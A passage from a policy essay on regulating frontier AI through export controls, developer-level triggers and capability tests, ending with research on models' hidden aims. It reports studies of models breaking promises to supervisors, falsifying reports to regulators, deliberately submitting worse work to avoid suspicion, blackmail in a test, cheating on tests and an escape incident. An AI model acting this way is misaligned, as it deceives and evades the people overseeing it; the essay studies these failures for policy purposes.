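Harvard Law Review suggests the government would probably reply that foreign companies can use access for distillation, as Anthropic itself has complained of Chinese laboratories doing. Access would then be a slow way of taking the technology. But in a similar case, the deemed-export rule excludes the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

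The argument about dangerous outputs is more promising. If a model writes software that is on the control list, sending that software to a buyer abroad looks much like an ordinary export of technology. Just Security treats this as a separate problem that debates about chips and weights have largely left out, since an adversary doesn't need a copy of the model to benefit from its answers. But Lutnick's letter was about the models as a whole and did not specify which controlled items their answers would help anyone make.

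Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so the courts have had little chance to settle the question. The critics seem to have the better argument as the rules are now worded. But that is a weakness of the American statute, not of end-use control in general. Congress could write a rule that covers access to a service and names the forbidden users and purposes.

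The list entry that the administration dropped in 2025 would have had a firmer legal basis, but it might not have helped. It would have covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only if their training had reached its compute threshold. A control on weights would also have let every foreign customer keep using the running models, while barring some of Anthropic's own foreign-national researchers from the weights. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading laboratories as high as 70%, though many of them will be citizens or permanent residents.

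### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the order, President Trump had set up a quite different process through Executive Order 14409, which directs several agencies to build a classified set of tests for AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". This is the kind of capability threshold that lawmakers elsewhere have struggled to write, but the public can't see it.

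Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. These steps are voluntary, and the president stated that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

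The case for calling the process a licensing system rests mainly on what happened next. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had planned an open launch but changed course at the government's request. On 8 July the administration let OpenAI release the model broadly. When a congressman asked at the July hearing what would make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

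Critics on both left and right have concluded that the administration is now licensing AI models in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, calls the executive order a de facto involuntary licensing regime. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But it objects that a president can now decide who gets the most powerful models, and when, without any law from Congress. It points out that officials could secretly approve one political party as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other.

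The June order did not, strictly speaking, contradict the president's promise not to require licences, although the Center for American Progress also considers it a stark contradiction. The promise was only that the section of the executive order containing it creates no licensing power. Another section preserves the agencies' existing powers, and Lutnick used one of those for the June order. This distinction is unlikely to reassure a developer deciding whether to show the government its next model.

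The term "licensing" is in one way too generous, because AI developers have no public equivalent of the published criteria, expected decision and right of appeal that an airline has when it applies for a licence. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House said it had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the campaign group Protect Democracy sued four government bodies on 1 September for the text, the names of participating companies and the legal basis. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether companies could share those models with foreign governments.

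Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking test would help developers train for it and might show attackers what the government fears most. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* contrasts the framework with the chip controls, where any company can read the threshold and work out which side of it a product is on. It suggests keeping the detailed tests classified while publishing a simpler measure of compute or capability, so developers at least know when to expect a review.

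### What carries over to AI

The structure of the Chemical Weapons Convention is probably the most useful template for AI law. Its lists of chemicals determine who has to report and whom inspectors visit, but its ban on chemical weapons also covers chemicals that aren't listed. A compute threshold or a capability test could similarly select AI developers for reporting and inspection. A broader duty, such as not releasing a model that the developer knows or should know creates a serious danger, could then apply to everyone. A developer that trained a dangerous model below the threshold would avoid the routine reports but would still be breaking the law. Most frontier AI laws instead impose nearly all their duties only above the threshold.

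The treaty's condition about types and quantities also has a rough equivalent for AI. Suppose a customer says it is a small security firm testing one client's website. If its account uses a model to probe 5,000 unrelated addresses at night, the activity doesn't fit the stated purpose, and the company hosting the model can see that without knowing the customer's intent. Part 744's definition of knowledge could also apply, so that a host could not escape responsibility by declining to look.

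End-use controls may even suit hosted models better than machine tools. The exporter of a machine tool learns about the buyer once, before shipping, and can't easily get the tool back. Canada had the same problem with its reactor. An AI company deals with its customers continuously and can cut off an account in seconds. The June order showed how quickly a company can do this, but also that a company that doesn't know who its customers are can only cut off everyone. If governments want end-use rules for AI, they will have to require more identity checks, at least for the most dangerous functions, and those checks would reduce privacy.

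Nobody can recall model weights once they are published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that after publication, export controls work only at other chokepoints. Nuclear inspectors can detect missing material by weighing plutonium and counting fuel rods, but a file can be copied without anything going missing. Graylin and Rosenwasser similarly contrast a deployed model with enriched uranium. They note that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, the day after the June order and advertised it as free of borders. The order gave foreign customers a good reason to try the model, though it can't have caused Z.ai to build it, since that must have taken months.

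Export law is also poorly suited to controlling AI because it exists to keep technology from foreigners. It does little to prevent harm from a domestic criminal, a careless American company or an accident during testing, and no export was involved when models broke into Hugging Face.

Export control's emergency powers are worth copying, but with better limits. Lists will always miss something, and a government that learns a model can help attackers shouldn't have to wait a year for a new rule. BIS followed its private letter on the A100 with a public rule in less than two months, but it followed its private letter on Fable 5 with private negotiations and a secret framework. Mayer Brown points to 0Y521, a temporary category that BIS already has on the Commerce Control List. Entries are public and expire after a year unless BIS extends them or makes them permanent. The Center for American Progress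 would give the president temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly an override by Congress. Either approach would let the government act quickly but require it to explain itself soon afterwards.

All of these systems test for a harmful purpose in a person, a company or a state, so they have no test for an aim that a model acquired in training. India could be asked to promise not to build a bomb, but there is no equivalent promise to seek from a model.

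## Can the law target the developer, or combine several triggers?

A leading AI company may replace its best model several times a year, but it usually keeps the same owners, budget and security staff. An entity-based rule relies on this stability and covers a company because of a feature of the company itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed such a rule for the most advanced AI in July 2025. The laws closest to their proposal combine a test of the company with a test of its models.

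### A trigger based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Without the second condition, a well-funded new laboratory could work for a year before any rules applied. Covered research is work on models meant to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, so a carmaker that spent $2 billion on driverless cars would not be covered. The $1 billion threshold is only an example, and lawmakers could count spending on compute alone.

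Some dangers at an AI company do not come from any particular model. A developer might guard a powerful new training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and uses it to train its own models. An employee might sabotage the systems that protect the company against dangerous behaviour. The company might quietly abolish the internal checks meant to prevent both. A law that regulated only how companies handle models could leave all of these dangers uncovered.

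Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a very capable agent that contains no knowledge of how to make biological weapons, and a much weaker model that does. Each might pass its own safety test, but someone at the company could connect them. A regulator that looked at the company's work as a whole would be more likely to notice the combination.

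A company trigger also avoids some arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and give them new tools. If every new model requires a report, someone has to decide which changes make a model new. Under an entity-based law, a company could instead report at regular intervals on any new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it is training, storing or offering. It would also report major decisions between those regular reports, so the regulator would still have to define "major".

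Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need revising less often than a compute threshold. This is plausible because a company that learns to train models more cheaply will probably spend the savings on more research. It would then stay above a spending threshold even if its models fell below a compute threshold.

### Why banks and drugs have different rules

American law mostly regulates drugs product by product, but it regulates banks largely as companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that a drug maker can rarely make a pill riskier after shipping it, while a bank's mismanagement can make a safe financial product risky overnight. An AI company that runs a model for millions of customers is more like the bank. It can change the model, its tools or its safeguards at any time, and one faulty model can compromise others it helps train or monitor.

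The comparison works less well for published models. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do little to make those copies safer or more dangerous, so they resemble the pill. Authorities also inspect drug factories, so drug regulation is not purely about products either.

Banking also shows how a size threshold can fail. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically face the strictest federal rules from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion at the end of 2022. When it collapsed the following March, the government protected all its deposits, including those above the insurance limit, because it feared the panic would spread.

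### Small firms, published weights and foreign developers

A cheap but dangerous model from a small firm is the hardest case for an entity-based rule. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. A firm that could match V3 for $50 million in total would spend a twentieth of the proposed $1 billion threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if models well behind the frontier could help many people build weapons, entity-based rules might not be enough, though they think the rules would still be necessary. Governments might then need strict controls on possessing and using models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, and admit that they have no "very good answer" for the remaining risks. The evidence from 2026 that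 strong models need less compute makes this gap in entity-based rules larger than it looked when they wrote.

An entity-based law can govern a developer's decision to publish a model's weights. It could require a large developer to test how easily others could remove the model's safeguards and to have its board approve the release. But it would not cover a small company that later fine-tuned the model to attack computers.

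Foreign developers are a problem for any national law, whatever its trigger. A foreign company that sells to Americans must accept American rules or risk losing those customers, but a Chinese laboratory that only publishes weights has no such sales to lose. American auditors may also be unable to see its accounts. A dollar threshold also applies unevenly across countries, because the same research costs less where salaries are lower.

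A large company might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already has ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that the tactic would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. California and New York address the problem by combining the revenue of affiliated companies.

### California's and New York's combined tests

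California's SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and nothing to sell would escape these duties because it would have no revenue. The duties it escaped would include those on internal use, even though it would be using its models only internally. A test based on the developer's spending would cover such a laboratory.

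The compute threshold determines both whether a company is covered and which of its models the main duties concern. In the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the safety framework, the summaries of internal risk and the incident reports all concern "frontier models", which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a company has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and a better one with 8 × 10^25. These duties apply only to the first. The law encourages the company to report serious incidents involving the second, but does not require it to.

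SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Companies must report harm from such a risk, but they must report stolen weights or a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. The breach of Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the escape counted under a separate clause about models that deceive their developers in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

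California may correct some of these problems. By 1 January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to change SB 53's definitions. It has to consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law covers it, and whether outsiders can check. Spending meets both standards well, because companies set budgets and auditors examine accounts. The legislature also acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law.

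New York started with a test closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as first passed, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the version she signed on 27 March 2026 as a substantial overhaul that closely tracks California's law. The amended act replaced the spending test with one based on the developer's revenue.

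The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has California's 10^26 and $500 million thresholds and the same restriction to frontier models. It is stricter in other ways:

- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.
- A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement naming its main owners. It must also pay a share of the cost of supervision.
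- A new office will run the system inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers.

The act exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The first penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the heavier tier. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley.

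### South Korea's two tiers

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, keeps its use and compute triggers separate. The use trigger covers "high-impact AI", meaning systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas. These areas include drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, loans and school assessment, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The government can add areas by decree. Providers must have a risk-management plan, explain how the system works, ensure human oversight and keep records.

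The second tier covers any system that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, uses state-of-the-art technology and could have a broad effect on fundamental rights, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Its provider must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. In early 2026 no Korean model had reached the compute threshold.

The act also applies a company test to foreign providers without a Korean office. They must appoint a local representative if they have total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million), AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of a million Korean users a day. This gives the ministry somebody to contact, though it would not help with a laboratory that publishes model weights and runs no service.

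Enforcement is light so far. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, about $20,000, although the ministry can also order a provider to suspend or correct a violation. The ministry is deferring most investigations and fines for at least the first year.

The use tier is also narrower than it looks, because the ministry's guidelines treat a company that buys hiring software as a user whom the act protects, not as a business with duties. If a Korean bank screened applicants with AI, the software's supplier would have to manage the risks, but the bank would not. This is strange because the bank chooses the criteria and sees who gets rejected.

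### The federal bills of 2026

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would create three tiers of developer. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four co-sponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill's referral to House committees that day as the latest action. It will lapse on 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first.

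The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has a lowest tier that covers any company that has begun training a model using more than 10^26 operations. These companies would have to publish a report on each new frontier model they deploy and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The stricter tiers depend on revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. Large developers would also have to publish safety frameworks, register with the Commerce Department and pay for yearly audits. Very large ones would need a licensed outside organisation to judge, at least every six months, whether their safeguards are adequate, including for internal use.

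A loss of control would be reportable even if it injured nobody, so the bill would probably have covered an incident like the Hugging Face breach if one of the models was above the threshold.

Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that tying coverage to research spending would spare smaller innovators. But a company has to meet the compute threshold before its spending matters. One that spent $10 billion on models just below 10^26 would be in no tier. Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, which is a serious flaw if better training methods keep reducing the compute a dangerous model needs.

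The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need written reasons, last 90 days unless renewed, and be open to challenge in court. These terms would address many complaints about the June order against Anthropic. The bill would make this the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. They might still use export controls if they gave another reason, such as foreign espionage, or if the model was below the 10^26 threshold.

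Publishing a model's weights would require a new report. An emergency order would also cover modified copies of the restricted model and later models trained largely on its output. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and people knowingly acting with them, so it would probably not apply to a stranger who had already downloaded the weights.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, uses a system's traits as its trigger. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in a November headline that the bill would "criminalize today's AI". A ban on traits could cover small firms that a spending test misses, but regulators would have to show that a system has the trait, which raises the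 same difficulties as capability testing. The bill has not become law and will lapse on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

| Law or bill | What brings a developer under it | What adds heavier duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Training a model above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | In force since January 2026 |
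| New York's RAISE Act | Same | Same | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | A high-impact use, or a system above 10^26 that meets two further conditions | None | In force, with most fines deferred |
| FRONTIER Act | Training a model above 10^26 operations | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion; then above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Referred to committees in July 2026 |
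| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Building superintelligence or a system with precursor traits | None | Introduced in September 2026 |

### A layered design

Lawmakers could use each trigger for a different purpose. Compute or spending would determine which developers are covered, evaluations would determine how strict their duties are, and use-based rules would protect people in areas such as hiring. If meeting either the compute or the spending test were enough, each test could cover developers that the other misses. The American laws and the FRONTIER Act instead require a developer to meet all of their tests, so each extra test excludes some developers from the heavier duties.

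Suppose the law applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. It also requires the hacking test described earlier, in which a model counts as dangerous if it can attack 20 of 100 programs.

A large developer spends $4 billion a year and is about to train a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If it has never trained a larger one, SB 53 does not cover the company, but the layered law does, on both grounds. Before training, the company notifies the regulator and sets out how it will protect its weights, screen its staff and manage the combined risks from all its models. Before employees start using the new model, the company runs the hacking test in a sealed environment, and the model succeeds on 35 programs.

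That score brings stricter duties. The company must limit the agent's network access, have a person approve changes to security software, and let outside assessors check the containment. A score of five would have brought only the basic duties. When a bank later uses the model to screen applicants, the bank must check for discrimination and the developer must disclose known limitations. A firm that uses it to write advertisements does not have to file anything.

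A small developer has 25 employees, spends $12 million a year and trains a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, partly on a larger model's output. The developer is below both thresholds. It has no paperwork if the model sorts receipts for accountants, but if it sells the model for screening job applicants, the hiring rules apply as they would to a large company.

This case is harder when a small model turns out to be very good at attacking software. Its developer would be bound by a general duty not to release a model it should know is dangerous, and a regulator could test the model and designate it. Lawmakers could also set a lower threshold for specialised models. President Biden's 2023 executive order did this for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, setting their reporting threshold at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one. A similar rule could require anyone training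 a model specifically for hacking to run the test first.

That would still miss a general programming assistant that accidentally became good at hacking. If the firm published the weights before anyone tested the model, the regulator would be too late. The layered design narrows this gap but cannot close it without requiring thousands of harmless developers to test their models.

### Cost, overlap and differences between states

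Each added layer requires more lawyers, auditors and forms, but the burden is modest for the companies that the first layer selects. For example, 50 compliance staff at $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year, or 2% of a $1 billion annual research budget. Most small developers would pay nothing under that layer. The use-based rules would cost more because they reach many more firms, which is a good reason to keep the list of covered uses short.

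Critics of the Korean law worry about overlap. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that one system could fall under both tiers and face two sets of requirements. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a technology think tank, objects that blunt triggers could misdirect oversight. Two sets of duties are reasonable if they deal with different dangers. A regulator that checks whether a system rejects too many women learns nothing about whether it could break out of a test environment. Demanding the same information twice is wasteful, but lawmakers can avoid much of this. SB 53 already lets a developer put the required disclosures in its usual system card, and both California and New York can accept equivalent federal incident reports.

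Differences between state laws are a smaller problem for frontier developers than they might have been. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that states might count training compute differently, so a model could be covered in one state but not another. New York avoided this by copying California's definitions almost word for word. The remaining differences are mostly in developers' duties, and a company can often satisfy both states by following the stricter rule, such as reporting every incident within 72 hours. Illinois's audit requirement adds a cost, but one audit report could serve several states if they agreed to accept it.

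The FRONTIER Act would go further and replace most of these state rules. It would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting obligations on AI developers for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still regulate deployers, protect children and enforce general laws. This division is sensible because the same few companies supply models to the whole country, while states already supervise many of the employers and insurers that use them.

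But the bill would ban state rules for developers of any size, while its own duties begin at 10^26 operations of training compute. If a small firm trained a dangerous model with a tenth of that compute, the firm would have no federal reporting duties, and California could not pass the additional law that SB 53 anticipates. Congress could fix this by limiting the ban to developers that the federal law covers.

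## Which approach fits AI systems whose intentions are unknown?

Security analysts often divide a threat into capability, intention and opportunity. A burglar must be able to pick the lock, want to steal, and find the house empty. If any of these is missing, there is no burglary, so a householder can buy a better lock without knowing what passers-by want.

When an AI system does harm, the intention behind it may be the user's or the system's own. Suppose an accounting firm's AI agent copies clients' bank details to an outside server. The clients lose the same data whether an employee told the agent to copy the details, planning to sell them, or asked only for a tidy set of accounts and the agent copied them in pursuit of some aim it acquired in training.

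End-use rules depend on what people intend to do with a product. An export official can ask the buyer of a machine tool what it is for. The buyer knows the answer and may lie, but the official can check the reply against the buyer's other purchases. The general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention likewise depends on what people and governments intend. Nobody can give a comparable answer about an AI system's own aims. The user sees only its behaviour, and the developer chose the training but not necessarily the resulting aims. The system's own account of its aims is weak evidence, because training also shaped how it describes itself.

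*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses "motivations" for high-level features inside a model that influence its behaviour, without claiming that the model feels desires. For legal purposes, "intention" likewise need only mean that a system tends to push towards some outcome across many situations, even when instructed otherwise.

### The argument from unreadable aims

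The case for capability triggers can start from this difficulty. It has four premises:

1. Nobody can yet read an AI system's aims reliably.
2. The threat of punishment may not deter a system.
3. Nobody can undo some harms or adequately compensate the victims.
4. A system's capabilities limit how much harm it can do, whatever its aims.

If all four are true, lawmakers can't screen systems for bad aims, rely on penalties or wait for the first disaster. They can still ask what a system can do. On this argument, legal duties should begin once a system could cause irreversible harm, even if there is no evidence that it is inclined to.

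This argument is about harm that originates with the system, so it applies much less to fraudsters who use a chatbot, because they know what they are doing and may fear prison.

### Can anyone read a model's aims?

Good behaviour is ambiguous evidence of a model's intentions. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores the model's attempts. If the grader rewards working code, a model whose goal is to help the user and a model whose goal is a high score will both write it. They will behave differently only when the grader rewards something other than what the user wants.

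Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI created that conflict artificially in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

The researchers began with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. They wrote thousands of fictional memos, news articles and manuals in which the grader preferred one style and OpenAI's leadership preferred the other, then fine-tuned a copy of the model on them. They trained a second copy with the preferences swapped. If both copies followed the style they associated with the grader, the researchers could conclude that beliefs about the grader had influenced the choice. The documents described only what people and graders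 preferred, not how AI models behaved, so the model had no example to imitate.

The researchers described both sides of the conflict because an earlier version of the method, which described only one party's preference, had failed. Models tended to assume that the other parties wanted the same thing. The final experiment compared four parties in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU laws on programming style. The researchers tested each of the six pairs on three matters of style, in two directions, so they needed 36 fine-tuned copies of each of the four saved versions, or 144 in all.

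Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier versions did. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets and smaller or uncertain on the other two. Choices between the other parties changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that the later versions were simply better at absorbing documents.

Højmark and colleagues then tested the model on a programming task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete the task only by breaking that promise. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

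| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader favoured finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader favoured honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise at close to the same 87% rate before it had seen any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. It largely stopped lying when it learned that the grader would disapprove. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

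To check the method, the researchers also trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but it failed on three of four sets of tasks for the copy trained to please users. It also detected a difference in a model that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on programming tests. On one matter of style, the cheating model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

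This is good evidence that training can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks the grader rewards. It does not show that the version of o3 that OpenAI released behaves this way, because the tested versions had no safety training. All the evidence about changes during training comes from one run, and most of the tasks were short. The method also cannot distinguish a model that values high scores for their own sake from one that seeks them to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification. The second would be more dangerous, because it would have no reason to please graders once they could no longer affect it.

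The result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. This was one person's course project, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result can simply mean the fine-tuning didn't work. Still, it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has the same effect.

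The study refines the first premise by showing that researchers can measure some of a model's aims if they have deep access to the model and already suspect what those aims are. They can't yet inspect a model and list all its aims. A regulator who used this method to test whether a model serves the grader or the user would learn nothing about a third aim that nobody had thought to test for.

A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals more. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, which describes a model that obtained the correct answers without permission and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". But written reasoning is incomplete. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where neither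 the task nor the model had mentioned one.

Evidence is also encouraging for faults that researchers already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten such faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the faults, also worked on larger models, and did better than methods from 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the agents could check their progress against benchmarks, and a regulator worried about an unknown aim has no such benchmark.

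Even a known fault can be hard to trace. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that sometimes resorted to blackmail in a highly artificial test. Removing the training examples that seemed responsible often worked surprisingly poorly. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the blackmail, while deleting the prompts did not. The researchers still did not know which features of the data were responsible.

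### How training can spread an aim nobody chose

A developer does not have to reward a trait for it to become more common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain this with an equation from evolutionary biology, where a trait can spread because it tends to accompany others that help an animal reproduce. For a trait that observers can identify from a model's answers, the equation is:

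ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

T is the share of answers with the trait, and ΔT is how much that share changes in one step of training. For each answer, s is 1 if the answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and ω is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The covariance is positive if training tends to make answers with the trait more likely. The trait then spreads, whether or not it helped those answers score well.

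Suppose a model solves arithmetic problems that come with a hint from another person, and the grader rewards only correct answers. At first, 20% of the model's answers copy the hint. If most hints are right, copied answers will often score well. If one round of training makes each copied answer 1.2 times as likely and every other answer 0.95 times as likely, the share of copied answers rises to 24%. If copied answers kept the same relative advantage for ten rounds, their share would reach about 72%, even though nobody intended to reward copying.

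Soubki and colleagues tested the equation in a similar experiment on a small language model with half a billion parameters. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes in how much wrong hints influenced the model. An important limit is that a trait can't spread this way if none of the model's answers show it to begin with. Researchers also have to define the trait before they can track it.

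Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses the same question for larger-scale training. It presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more common. The researchers tested it on several training set-ups and models.

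Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post with a simplified mathematical model, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts. If the AI uses them all on one game, it can learn tricks that work only in that game. If it makes 100 attempts at each of 100 games, it gets little practice at any one trick, but the habit of working out what the grader checks could help in all of them. The post assumes that reward-seeking helps on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as specific skills do, and its author acknowledges that some of the mathematical model's other assumptions are unrealistic. Varied training should also favour useful general skills such as arithmetic and careful planning, so it need not produce a reward-seeker.

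None of this work shows that a model on sale has a dangerous aim. The framework concerns which traits spread, not how much damage they will do, and the broader judgements about AI risk presented with it are the Apollo authors' alone. The framework does undermine the reassuring assumption that a model will have only the aims its developer meant to reward. Developers want models that can do many kinds of work, and the varied training that produces such models may also favour reward-seeking.

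It is also hard to predict how trained aims will carry over to new situations. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 training sequences and over 250 unfamiliar environments because, they write, researchers still lack a principled understanding of this. The first premise therefore holds for now, although researchers can detect and reduce some specific aims. Better methods could eventually make it false, so lawmakers should not write it into a statute as a permanent fact.

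### Would punishment deter an AI system?

A threat deters people if they expect to be caught and dislike the penalty. The penalty also has to fall on whoever made the decision. It isn't clear that any of this applies to an AI system.

A fine can't deter an AI system that owns no money and doesn't want any. Fines work on companies because their owners and managers lose money, but there is no one inside an AI model to bear that loss. The seemingly more direct threat of switching the system off may also fail, because a model can run as thousands of copies, and deleting one may not deter the others.

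Some researchers are trying to build systems that would not mind being switched off. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) work on training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Such an agent might prefer a good hour of work to a bad one, but would have no preference between one hour of work and two. It should therefore not resist being shut down after the first hour. This would be a valuable safety feature, but it would presumably also make the threat of shutdown useless as a deterrent.

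A system that did care about being shut down or retrained could respond to the threat by avoiding the forbidden act, or by committing it and hiding it. Hiding is more attractive when supervision is poor, which is also when effective deterrence is most needed.

The o3 experiment suggests that models can respond to something like a penalty. The late version mostly kept its promise when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer could use this by giving low scores in training to any action that would be a crime if a person did it. But a model might learn to obey only when it detects signs that it is being checked. As models get better at recognising tests, they may also get better at recognising when nobody is checking.

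This weakens Stoica's comparison with human crime, which relies partly on holding AI systems accountable. Legal penalties can still deter the companies that train and use the systems. A developer that expects to be penalized for its agent's break-ins has a reason to contain the agent, even if the law doesn't deter the agent itself. But the developer can prevent only what it can foresee or control, and the threat of damages is a weaker deterrent when the possible harm exceeds the developer's assets. The second premise is plausible, but it is a reason to direct the law at people and companies rather than to give up on penalties.

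### What capability can and cannot limit

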